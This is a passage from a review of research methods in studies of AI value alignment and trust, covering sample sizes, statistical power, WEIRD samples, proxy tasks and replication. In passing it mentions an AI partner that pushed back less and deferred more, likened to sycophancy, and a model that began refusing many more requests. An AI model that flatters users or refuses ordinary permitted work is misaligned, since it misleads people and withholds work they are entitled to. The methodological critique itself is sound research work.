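They pass a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and counts results as significant up to and including the last one whose *p*-value is below its rank × 0.05 / the number of tests. In Experiment 2, perceived performance ranks eighth, so its threshold is 8 × 0.05 / 12, or 0.033. The single result from Experiment 1 fails this correction too. The evidence that people felt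 they did better is therefore reasonable but weaker than the evidence that they trusted the robot more.

Correcting for multiple tests means a small study must observe a larger effect to reach significance. With a threshold of 0.007, a study of 24 people needs an observed *dz* of about 0.60, so significant results exaggerate small effects even more. Researchers can reduce this problem by naming one main outcome in advance.

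### How researchers choose sample sizes

Small samples have long been normal in this field. *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) examined the studies presented at the 2014 conference. The most common sample size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of studies had fewer than 30 people. Many were interviews or usability tests, for which small samples can be reasonable. But the in-person experiments in which everyone tried every condition averaged 17 people. Caine puts the power of such a study, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 49% for a "large" effect, but that figure matches a *dz* of 0.5, which researchers usually call medium. For a *dz* of 0.8, the usual benchmark for a large effect, power would be about 87%.

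More recent samples are larger. In the papers that Ortloff and colleagues analysed, the median was 28.5 people for within-subjects comparisons and 50 for comparisons between groups. A language model extracted these statistics. In a check against 25 papers, it missed about a third of the effect sizes, but the only errors in the values it extracted were two missing minus signs. A study with 50 people in two equal groups has 80% power to detect an effect only if *d* is about 0.8 or more. Apart from people noticing the personalisation, none of the benefits of personalising a chatbot came close to that size.

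Sample sizes vary widely in studies of robots and other artificial agents. The 84 studies in *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) had 60 participants on average, with a standard deviation of 75. The 146 studies in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) had an average of 164 participants and a range of 8 to 945. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026), a review of robot studies that used virtual or augmented reality, found that many still relied on small or pilot samples.

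Researchers often give no reason for their sample size. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, found that only 5 of 68 experimental papers at two robotics conferences reported a power analysis, and two of those five analyses were done after data collection.

Failing to justify a small sample would matter less if researchers drew modest conclusions from it. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 papers about AI systems that explain their outputs. Of these papers, 88.2% gave no justification for their sample size and 68.2% drew conclusions about people or users in general. Among the quantitative studies, Peters and Carman found no evidence that those with broader conclusions had larger samples. Their rule was strict, since they classified a paper as overgeneralising if its abstract or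 discussion contained even one sweeping sentence. But later papers often cite just such a sentence, for example "people prefer this kind of explanation".

A power analysis does not guarantee a sensible sample, because the result depends on the effect size that researchers assume. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) had little comparable work to draw on, so it assumed a medium effect (*f* = 0.25, where *f* measures differences across conditions) and calculated that it needed 28 people. A small effect (*f* = 0.10) would have required about 160. A sample of 28 is least able to show that an effect is absent, which is what the second half of the title claims. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) took the same medium effect from related work, calculated that it needed 27 or 28 people, and rounded up to 32 to match the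 norms of its field.

Caine warns that a sample size is not appropriate just because many others have used it. Even so, *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites Caine's survey partly to justify its sample of 100 as larger than usual. The paper also has a better justification, a power analysis showing that it needed at most 37 people in each of its two groups, and each group had 50.

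### Sample sizes with better reasons

Park and colleagues expected a *dz* of 0.3 in their advisor study, based on a pilot with 72 people. The 95% interval from a pilot of that size would run from roughly 0.06 to 0.54, and if the true effect were at the lower end, the study would have needed more than 2,000 people. They recruited 121, more than their calculation called for, which gave them some protection against a smaller effect than expected. With that sample, they would have had about 90% power for a *dz* of 0.3, but only about 59% for a *dz* of 0.2.

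In the main study, participants preferred shared reasons to shared decisions by 10 points. This corresponds to a *dz* of about 0.3, about the same effect size as in the pilot. But the sample size was chosen for that comparison, so the study's null results on other comparisons deserve less weight.

Akbulut and colleagues based the sample size for their five-day trial of personalised chatbots on a smallest effect of interest, the smallest difference they would consider important, rather than on an earlier estimate. They set it at *d* = 0.30. They then simulated the trial 5,000 times, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, and found that they needed 380 people per group, or 1,140 in total, to detect such an effect at least 90% of the time. Only 992 people finished, but about 331 per group still gives 97% power for *d* = 0.30 before any correction.

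Because of this planning, the trial's null results are informative. If personalisation had increased closeness by 0.30 standard deviations, the trial would probably have detected it. But it had only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.10, so the question remains open for anyone who thinks a benefit that small is worth having.

Testing a complicated hypothesis takes more people. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested whether the effect of AI support depended on both the model's accuracy and the correct answer to each item. The researchers estimated from simulations that they needed 340 people, 85 in each of four groups. They had to recruit 551, because 209 met the criteria for exclusion. They recruited in batches and checked only whether enough eligible people had taken part, not what the results were. Testing after each batch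 and stopping once a result was significant would have made a false positive more likely.

### When a small study is defensible

In *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, Fischer (2020) objects to a guide for robot researchers whose example study has 64 people per condition. A school class has only 20 to 30 children, and many workplaces and care homes are also too small for such a study. Fischer argues that if journals insist on large samples, researchers will retreat to the laboratory, where they learn little about how robots affect ordinary life. Laboratory studies with robots are also slow, since someone has to supervise each session and keep the robot working.

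Part of this conflict goes away when each participant can try both versions. Bartlett and colleagues give the same figure of 64 people per group, or 128 in total, for detecting a *d* of 0.5 between two separate groups. If everyone tries both versions and their two scores correlate at 0.5, about 34 people are enough. The study needs more people if the correlation is lower, and the design fails if the first version changes how people respond to the second.

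Small samples also suit early exploration. Caine argues that no threshold makes a sample valid, because each extra participant adds some information, though less and less. Ten people may be enough to show that hardly anyone notices an AI's values, and researchers can then fix the materials before paying for a large trial. Bartlett and colleagues accept underpowered studies of groups that are hard to recruit in large numbers, such as very old people, if the researchers report the power and word their conclusions cautiously. They also see an ethical problem in asking people to take part in a study that can teach little.

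Another defence of small studies is that their results can be combined. Three unbiased studies of 25 people can be nearly as informative as one study of 75, but only if all three are published regardless of their results and someone combines them in a meta-analysis. Kay, Nelson and Hekler (2016), in *Researcher-Centered Design of Statistics*, found only 56 meta-analyses in a major library of computing research. Reviewers have since combined more than a hundred experiments on AI-assisted decisions. There are too few experiments on robots that learn a user's priorities to do the same, and several of the publications report on the same participants.

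These arguments justify running small studies and trusting them when they find an effect as large as the trust gap in the search game, but not treating a null result from 24 people as evidence that alignment leaves performance unchanged.

Researchers can also gain statistical power without recruiting more people by choosing participants who resemble one another. The tutorial *gaining power (1)* explains that people in a narrow group differ less in knowledge and skill, so an effect is easier to see. However, the result may not hold for anyone outside the group. The similarity among Bhat and Shi's students probably made the trust gap easier to detect, but it also makes it harder to know who else would trust the robot.

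## Who takes part in the studies

Bhat and Shi's robots learned the priorities of students at one American university. Many other alignment studies have also recruited students, or members of online panels in a few rich countries. Psychologists call such people WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Joseph Henrich and colleagues introduced the term in 2010, when they showed that American participants, often undergraduates, give unusual results on many psychological measures. Findings about WEIRD participants may not hold for most people.

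### Why it matters more when values are under study

The problem affects all research on how people use technology, but research on personal alignment more than most. Researchers testing whether a larger button is easier to press decide how much the buttons differ, but in an alignment study, the gap between the AI and the user depends partly on the user's values. If the participants all have similar values, one AI can suit nearly all of them, and adapting it to each person achieves little.

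Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose the harm from a mismatch is the square of the distance between the weight an AI puts on health and the weight its user does. If everyone gets an AI set to the group's average, the average harm equals the variance of the group's weights. For two equally large groups with the same standard deviation *s*, whose averages are *D* apart, it is

average harm = *s*² + (*D* / 2)²

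Suppose students put an average weight of 0.8 on health, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An AI set to their average does an average harm of 0.01. If an equal number of people from elsewhere join them, with weights that vary just as much but average 0.5, an AI set to the new average does an average harm of 0.0325. Perfect personal alignment would remove all the harm in either group, so its average benefit would be more than three times as large in the mixed group. Researchers who studied only the students could not detect this difference.

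Having similar participants is less of a problem when researchers choose a mismatched AI for each one, as Li and Xu did in their second experiment, because everyone then encounters a large mismatch. But people in some cultures may care more than others about whether an adviser shares their values, and a sample from one culture cannot show whether they do.

### Students and panel members

Bhat and Shi took the starting estimate for their first experiment from the student population they then tested, so it fitted their participants well. It might have been a poor fit for older people or for the soldiers whose work the game imitates.

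The hostage study drew participants from a wider range of countries. Mehrotra and colleagues recruited through the mailing lists of several universities. Of their 89 participants, 34 gave their background as Europe, 29 as Asia-Pacific, 13 as the Americas, 9 as the Middle East and Africa, and 2 as Oceania. But all were between 22 and 32 years old. The researchers wanted to check whether the link between similarity and trust varied with culture, but decided they had too few people from each region.

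The researchers were right not to compare regions. If each person counts as one observation, a comparison of even the two largest groups would have had 80% power to detect only a very large difference, such as a correlation of 0.80 in one region and 0.34 in the other.

Studies that recruit online reach a wider range of ages, but often in only one or two countries. In *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation* (2024), people brainstormed with AI assistants that expressed different values. The experiment had 180 participants aged 18 to 60, all in the United States. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) recruited only English speakers in the United States, and three quarters of them were white. *PRISM-X* is a rare exception, with participants born in 52 countries.

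Even the tools for measuring alignment have been tested on narrow samples. Hegemann and colleagues tested the questions for their scale of perceived alignment on 601 English speakers in the United States and Britain. If a translated version produced lower scores in Japan, researchers would not know whether people there saw less alignment or used the scale differently.

### What the audits found

Several teams have counted where participants in neighbouring fields come from. In *How WEIRD is CHI?* (2021), Linxen, Sturm and colleagues examined 2,768 papers with human participants from the 2016 to 2020 CHI conferences. They could identify the participants' country in only 39% of the papers. In those papers, 73% of the samples came from Western countries, which have less than 12% of the world's population. More than half of the world's countries supplied no samples.

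Convenience explains much of the reliance on Western participants, since 81% of the papers with a known country had recruited in a country where one of the authors worked. But the share of non-Western samples rose from 16% in 2016 to 30% in 2020. In papers that gave enough detail about education, about 70% of participants were university students or graduates.

Research on AI itself seems no less skewed toward Western populations. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) examined 128 papers from the main conference on the fairness and accountability of AI. According to *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), which compares this audit with others, 84% of those papers focused on Western populations.

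*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) reviewed 206 studies in which people judged an AI's explanations of its decisions. Of these, 48% did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 81% tested only people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries, 10% had mixed samples and 8% tested only people from elsewhere. The paper also cites an audit of robot research with results similar to those for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

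Researchers showed awareness that culture might affect their results in only 6% of the 206 studies. There is good reason to think it could. In the psychological research that Peters and Carman describe, Americans tended to explain behaviour by a person's beliefs or character, while people in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often mentioned social roles, rules and circumstances. None of the 206 studies tested whether people who differ in this way want different explanations from an AI. These differences might also matter for an adviser that shares its user's reasons, since "Go to the party because you are a caring person" and "go because friends should attend" recommend the same thing but may persuade different people.

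These audits show that unrepresentative samples are normal in the fields from which alignment researchers borrow their methods. They do not cover alignment studies as a group, and most of the papers they count were published before chatbots were widely used.

### Comparisons between cultures

No published experiment appears to have matched an AI's values to those of users in several cultures and compared the effects on trust or reliance, though a few come close.

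In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) varied an AI's style instead of its values. They analysed emails by 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each participant wrote three emails to an imagined supervisor in their own language, the first without help. For the other two, an AI offered a draft, one in the indirect, apologetic style more common in Japan and one in the direct style more common in the United States.

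The researchers measured reliance as the share of words in the final email that came from the draft. For Japanese participants it was 90.4% when the style suited their culture and 86.9% when it did not. For Americans it was 94.5% and 93.7%, and the difference was not significant.

The two groups are hard to compare, so this may not show that a cultural match matters more to Japanese users. The researchers analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, and 97% of the Japanese participants had done so, compared with 64% of the Americans. Some of the Americans who asked for neither said that they did not trust AI with delicate matters or wanted to express their own feelings. The analysis therefore left out the Americans most likely to reject a draft, and those who remained kept nearly everything, whatever its style.

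Emails moved 10 to 16 times further from people's usual style when the AI's draft didn't match that style than when it did. This is almost inevitable when people keep about 90% of a draft, because a draft in their own style barely shifts the email away from it. Keeping that much also means that the mismatch did little to protect people from the AI's influence. Nobody measured how a supervisor would have received the emails, so the study does not show whether a matched draft served its user better.

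Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) studied values more directly in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*. They asked 73 people in India and 76 in the United States to write short texts while GPT-4o suggested how to continue. Some participants first saw a chart of "the AI's values", which the researchers compiled from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Among those who saw a chart, people whose own answers were further from the AI's used less of its text.

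That fits the idea that people rely less on an AI that does not share their values, but it is a correlation, and the analysis did not control for country. Indian participants took an average of 44% of their text from the AI, and American participants took 18%. If the Indian participants' answers were also closer to GPT-4o's, some other difference between the two countries could explain the correlation.

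The randomised part of the experiment gives little support to the idea. People who saw the chart before doing anything else took 24% of their text from the AI, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. Another group saw the AI's values next to their own, which should have made any mismatch more obvious, but they relied on the AI no less than people who saw only the AI's values. Perhaps just learning that an AI has values made people write more themselves. Most of the suggestions were neutral on the values in the chart, so the experiment changed what people believed about the AI rather than how well it matched them.

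It is unclear which country responded more. Among people who saw the chart first, the AI's share of the text was 36% instead of 51% in India, and 11% instead of 22% in the United States. The difference is larger in India in percentage points but larger in the United States as a proportion. With about 20 people per group in each country, neither comparison is precise.

Larger studies can mislead in the same way. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to chatbots that varied in how humanlike they were. Participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States rated the most humanlike version as significantly more human than the least humanlike one, but those in Egypt, India and Japan did not. The researchers also report that effects on trust varied by country.

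The effect on perceived human-likeness was significant in three of the six countries, which is weak evidence that it depends on culture. Across all countries, the effect averaged 0.39 points on a five-point scale. Each version had about 100 users per country, so an effect of that size would be significant in a given country only about 62% of the time. Even if the effect were identical everywhere, we would expect it to be significant in three or four of the six countries. A convincing test has to compare the sizes of the effects between countries. Detecting a difference between two countries as large as the effect itself takes twice as many people in each country as detecting the effect in one.

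### Effects that travel and a label that is too crude

Cultures can differ in how much people trust AI without differing in how people respond to a change in the AI. If Nigerians rated every chatbot ten points higher than Americans did, an experiment that compared two chatbots within each country would find the same difference between them in both countries.

*CompanionSim* (2026) compared people in four countries, including the United States, Britain and Nigeria. Ratings of chatbots were highest in Nigeria, but reactions to companion-like behaviour did not differ significantly between the countries. Chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user, for example, were liked and trusted less. The study may have missed smaller differences in these reactions, but a difference in average ratings between countries is not enough reason to dismiss a result from one country.

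Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, argues that the world does not split neatly into WEIRD and non-WEIRD, and that the "non-WEIRD" label hides the complexity of the lives it covers. Lim, Rooksby and Cross, in *Social robots on a global stage*, reviewed two decades of research on culture and robots and found complicated relationships between the two rather than a simple divide.

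Linxen and colleagues make a similar point about their own audit, which classifies whole countries and ignores differences within them. About a fifth of their non-Western samples came from Argentina, Chile, Israel, Japan or South Korea, which all rank above the median for education, industry, wealth and democracy. Adding students from Seoul to a sample of students from Michigan would make the sample less Western, but no less educated or rich.

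For personal alignment, the spread of participants' values matters more than the number of countries they come from. A sample from one country that included farmers, pensioners and members of religious minorities might cover a wider range of priorities than university students from ten countries. Bhat and Shi could have shown the range in their sample by reporting the weights participants stated.

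### Who joins an online panel

Panels such as Prolific make it cheap to recruit beyond a campus, but their members differ from the general public. In *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), a survey of Prolific members in Germany, only about 2% did not use language models at all. The paper warns that such samples may overrepresent people who are good with technology, and that members may give answers that look good because they are familiar with research. Experienced participants in an alignment study could easily guess the hypothesis if they filled in a questionnaire about their values and then met an AI that shared them.

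Some studies also exclude people with little experience of AI. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), which studied manipulative behaviour by chatbots, accepted only people who had used a language model at least five times in the past month. This suited its aim of studying active users. In an alignment study, the same rule would exclude people who avoid AI because they feel it does not share their values, and they may have the most to gain from better alignment.

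Panels also differ in quality. Peters and Carman cite research that found participants on Prolific more attentive and honest than those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, yet three times as many of the studies they reviewed used Mechanical Turk as Prolific. Attention checks remove some careless participants. Hegemann and colleagues lost 72 of their 673 recruits, who either failed such checks or did not finish. But if people with less education or weaker English fail more often, excluding them narrows the sample further.

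Participants can also let a chatbot answer for them. In most surveys this would mainly make the data less reliable, but it could ruin an alignment study, because an AI built around a participant's answers to a values questionnaire would be matched to the chatbot instead of the person. A chatbot that gives the answers researchers seem to want would exaggerate the benefit of alignment, while one that gives every version the same rating would hide it. Attention checks offer limited protection, because a capable model can follow an instruction to tick a particular box.

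### Narrow samples and broad conclusions

A study that tests only one kind of person, such as Michigan students, can be sound as long as its conclusion is about people like them. Researchers go wrong when they draw conclusions about people in general without a reason to think that others would respond the same way.

Peters and Carman looked for sweeping claims in the 107 studies that reported their participants' background. As in their work on sample sizes, they counted a study if it made even one such claim.

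| Participants | Studies | Studies with a sweeping conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Only from WEIRD countries | 87 | 63 (72%) |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 (64%) |
| Only from other countries | 9 | 5 (56%) |

There was no sign that sweeping conclusions were more common in studies with mixed samples, although 11 such studies are too few to say much. They should be more common there if researchers fit their claims to their samples. Literature reviews rarely corrected the problem. Of the 34 that Peters and Carman examined, 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling, and 28 made sweeping claims of their own. Only one warned against overgeneralising, and Peters and Carman found that it overgeneralised too.

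They accept that a broad conclusion can be justified if researchers have grounds to believe that culture makes no difference to the effect, but they object that hardly any of the studies gave such grounds. Alignment researchers would find them especially hard to give, because many of them personalise AI on the assumption that people's values differ.

Bhat and Shi studied students, but they word their conclusion about when adapting to users helps as if it applied to everyone. Before relying on that conclusion to choose a rehabilitation robot, a hospital would need to check whether its patients' priorities are as similar to each other as the students' were.

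## Do the results repeat, and do they hold outside the laboratory task?

Even if the hospital's patients had priorities as similar as the students', the hospital would be choosing a rehabilitation robot based on results from a computer game about gunmen. That game, the hostage chat, the card game and the written dilemmas are all testbeds, simplified tasks that stand in for real use. Rehabilitation may differ from the game in a way that matters, or the result may be a fluke that would not recur even if other researchers repeated the game exactly.

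### What the testbeds leave out

Hardly anything was at stake in these experiments. Participants imagined the hostage, lost only points to the gunmen, and considered dilemmas that other people faced. A perfect score in the card game was worth only £2.88. When a mistake has no consequences, picking the adviser that seems most like oneself is an easy way to answer the researchers' question. Someone with savings or health to lose has more reason to ask how the adviser's earlier advice turned out, so low stakes probably exaggerate the effect of alignment on trust.

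Participants' inexperience probably exaggerates it too. In the hostage chat, someone who has never planned a rescue has little besides an agent's apparent values to judge it by, while a trained rescuer could judge the plan.

Most of the experiments also lasted no more than one session, which was too short for anyone to learn much about the AI's record. An early advantage can fade later, as it did for the warm chatbots in the month-long trial, and slow harms may not have started yet. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, report on a workshop of 13 researchers, regulators and other specialists. They argue that the risks of AI systems that remember their users build up gradually, and that surveys and randomised trials often miss them. For both reasons, a short test will tend to make an AI that people like at first look better than it is.

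Offering only two options has the opposite effect, because even a badly matched adviser will often recommend what the user wants. Suppose each option's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An adviser with unrelated priorities picks an option worth 0.5 on average. A perfectly aligned adviser picks the best option, which is worth 0.67 on average with two options and 0.91 with ten. The benefit of alignment rises from 0.17 to 0.41, so experiments with two options may understate it.

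Changes in users' preferences could bias the results in either direction. A patient may care most about avoiding pain in the first week and about climbing stairs in the sixth. An hour-long test would overstate the benefit of a robot matched to the patient only once, at the start, and understate the benefit of one that keeps learning, since the test would end before the continued learning could help.

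Users' freedom to quit could also make the real benefit of alignment either smaller or larger than an experiment measures. Suppose an aligned assistant saves its user four hours a month and a badly matched one wastes six. An experiment in which nobody can quit would measure a benefit of ten hours, but in real life the user would drop the bad assistant, so the benefit would be about four. Now suppose the badly matched assistant is irritating but saves three hours. The experiment would measure a benefit of one hour, but for people who would quit in annoyance and lose those three hours, the benefit would be four. Park and colleagues let participants refuse an adviser in the last part of their study, but the choices were hypothetical.

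Participants may also doubt what the researchers tell them. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, explains that experimental economists avoid deceiving participants partly because people who suspect a trick behave differently. The card game's instructions misled participants about how much the AI knew. A participant who guessed this might have ignored good advice, which would hide a benefit.

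These biases probably inflate the trust people report, but they could make the effect on people's outcomes look either larger or smaller than it is. Readers therefore can't apply the same correction to every result.

### When a simpler test gives the wrong answer

A study from before the chatbot era shows how much the task can matter. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. It explained each judgment with either photographs of similar plates or a list of ingredients. In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task (an artificial exercise that researchers use in place of the real one), in which they predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, people judged the plates themselves, 65 of them with the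 AI's advice and explanations.

| | With photographs | With ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI's decision (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when making one's own decision (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the photographs more in the proxy task and the ingredients more in the real one. When they made their own decisions, they caught fewer of the AI's errors with the explanations they trusted more. All these differences were statistically significant except the one for cases where the AI was right.

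Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the AI, whereas people making a decision can ignore it. Eleven people who thought aloud while making decisions mostly preferred the photographs, as people did in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to the explanations. The two main experiments used separate groups of people, so differences between the groups could partly explain the reversal. But the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

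Some alignment studies direct attention in a similar way. Li and Xu showed people how closely two agents' values matched their own, then asked whose advice they would take. Someone using software to prepare a tax return might never think about the software's values.

In a newer study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of test with real use. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as an internet search.

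| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as people with a model did, but its odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times as high.

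Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important details, and the person added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answers. The models typically offered about two possibilities per conversation. Only a third of all the possibilities they offered were right, and people were not very good at choosing between them.

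Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, predicted these failures. The models did well on exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while people using it scored below 20%. Where simulated patients were 10 percentage points better at choosing an action, real people were only two or three points better. How well simulated patients named conditions had no relationship to how well real people did. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose the wrong one.

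Bean and colleagues did not vary alignment, and their models date from 2024. Their test was also simplified, since participants read about a headache instead of having one. The result still matters for alignment, because a researcher who gives an AI someone's full values questionnaire is testing it the way Bean and colleagues tested the models without participants. In ordinary use, the AI would have to infer those values from what the person happened to mention, and the person would have to recognise the advice that suited them.

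### A field experiment on personality

No field experiment appears to have varied how well an AI's values match its user's. The closest one varied personality. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 1,258 Americans each spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a real think tank with an AI partner. The partner, a version of GPT-4o, could chat, rewrite the text and choose or generate images. The researchers randomly assigned each partner a high or low level of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They had already measured the same traits in the participants.

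The pairs produced 7,266 advertisements, and 1,168 other people rated the text, the image and how likely they were to click. Some pairings affected quality. The largest effect was for extraverts, whose advertisements were 0.39 standard deviations worse with a conscientious AI. The next two were that conscientious people did worse with an agreeable AI (0.29) and neurotic people did worse with a conscientious AI (0.26).

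Extraverts wrote better text with an extraverted AI, but people high in openness wrote better text with a conscientious one. Ju and Aral conclude that neither matching nor contrasting personalities is a reliable rule, and that designers would have to test each combination.

The effects also look larger than they are because they compare people at opposite ends of the personality scale. The 0.39 figure is the difference in the AI's effect between the most and the least extraverted person the questionnaire allows. If the standard deviation of extraversion scores were a quarter of the scale, the difference between two people one standard deviation apart would be only about 0.1.

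After correction for multiple tests, no pairing had a significant effect on how participants rated the teamwork, even though some pairings changed the quality of the advertisements. In the search game, by contrast, trust rose without a clear gain in performance. According to a model's analysis of the chat logs, the AI pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more in the three worst pairings, which may be one reason their advertisements were worse. This behavior resembles the sycophancy that hurt the student programmers.

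Ju and Aral then ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X. An advertisement whose text was rated one standard deviation better had a 7.0% higher click-through rate. They multiplied that 7.0% by 0.39 to estimate that a pairing can change clicks by about 2.7%.

That multiplication is the weak point of the field evidence. The 0.39 refers to overall quality, while the 7.0% refers to text alone. Advertisements with better text may also have differed in other ways that attracted clicks, so a change in quality that comes from pairing may not have the same effect. A more direct test compares clicks on advertisements from better-matched and worse-matched pairs. Ju and Aral planned that analysis in advance but report its results only in an appendix, while their main results link clicks to quality. They also disclose that they founded a company that sells AI personalisation services.

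Companies could produce better field evidence with little extra work. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run experiments on how AI affects human performance. One said that companies often release new products in stages anyway. If a company released a personalisation feature in some regions before others, for reasons unrelated to the users, researchers could compare users who had the feature with users who did not yet have it.

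### How often findings survive a repeat

The best-known benchmark for replication (repeating a study to see whether its result recurs) comes from the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers who published repeats of 100 psychology studies in 2015. According to Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 97% of the original studies had statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

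Researchers disagree about how bad this is. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (2025) cites the view that a healthy science should expect some failed replications, since methods and populations change. The halving of effects still calls for caution. If the true trust gap in the search game were half as large as measured, a repeat with 24 students would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting it. A repeat of that size would usually fail to detect the many smaller effects in this field.

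The corresponding figures for research on robots are unknown, as a 2024 IEEE RO-MAN workshop, *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, noted. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, argue that the field shares the habits that caused trouble in psychology, including small samples and weak theory. That is a reason to expect failures, but it doesn't show how many. Collins (2025), in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, similarly compares experiments on human-AI interaction to psychology before its reforms.

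Researchers have tried to repeat a few findings. *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) starts from its authors' failures to reproduce established findings on social facilitation, people's tendency to perform differently when others are present. Attempts to repeat findings about trust in robots have had mixed results, and they examined influences such as a robot's identity, not its values.

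Repeat studies are rare, partly for practical reasons. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* notes that laboratories use many different robots, which are often expensive or proprietary. A follow-up to the 2024 workshop, *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, plans "Many Robots" projects in which several laboratories would repeat the same study. The organisers still had to decide which studies to repeat, which robots to use, and how to persuade the original researchers to cooperate.

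No experiment on value alignment and trust appears to have been directly replicated. Bhat and Shi's second experiment cannot count as a repeat of their team's smaller study, because the two may share participants.

### What the studies of shared values say together

The experiments on shared values can still check one another's results as conceptual replications, which test the same question in a different way. In *Beyond Advocacy*, Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026) propose comparing two studies by their procedure, form of data, participants and analysis, each of which can be identical, similar or different. In a direct replication, the procedure, participants and analysis are identical, and the data are new but in the same form.

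The table applies the first two points to the value studies and the studies most similar to them, with the hostage study as the reference. The classifications are rough.

| Study | Procedure | Form of the data | Did people favour the similar AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Xu, second experiment | Similar: values from a questionnaire, shown on charts | Similar: ratings | Yes |
| Eder and colleagues | Different: debate about an opinion | Similar: ratings | Yes |
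| Verberne and colleagues | Different: driving simulator | Similar: ratings | Yes |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Different: kidney allocation | Different: changed decisions | Only when it disagreed with them |
| Park and colleagues | Similar: values from a questionnaire, expressed in advice | Different: choice of adviser | No clear lead for the fully matched adviser |

The studies that collected ratings had consistent results, although they varied quite different things. Three of them deliberately varied similarity, so their agreement is better evidence than the hostage study's correlation. The two studies that recorded choices or changed decisions give a less clear answer.

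The studies also conflict on whether people have to notice the match. The hostage study's conclusion depends entirely on perceived similarity, but Narayanan and colleagues found that the recommendations themselves had the effect.

Li and Xu's participants strongly preferred the like-minded agent, and Park and colleagues' participants did not. One explanation is that Li and Xu's participants saw only charts, while Park and colleagues' participants could read the advice. But the difference could also be due to the participants, the values compared or the answers allowed, which all varied between the two studies. Leichtmann and colleagues describe this as a general problem in fields with little theory, where researchers can attribute a failure to replicate to almost any difference between the studies.

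Researchers might settle the question by repeating Li and Xu's second experiment exactly, except that half the participants would see a sample of each agent's advice along with the charts.

### When the AI has changed or gone

Researchers can usually repeat an old psychology experiment with the same puzzles and questionnaires, but the AI model used in an earlier study may no longer exist. Companies update and withdraw their models, sometimes without notice. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed was planning a cybersecurity study when the model began refusing many more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

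Updating the system partway through can spoil even the original study. If every participant gets the new version on the same day, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result describes a changing system. If some participants get the new version while others still have the old one, the groups may no longer be comparable.

The problem is mild for experiments that fixed the AI's behaviour in advance. The hostage agents followed written scripts, the card game's AI gave preset levels of confidence, and Park and colleagues generated their advisers' replies before anyone took part. Anyone with the files could show the same material to new people. Eder and colleagues' participants talked to GPT-5 live. Transcripts of those conversations would let other researchers check the analysis or have new people rate the AI's answers, but wouldn't show how the AI would have answered a new participant.

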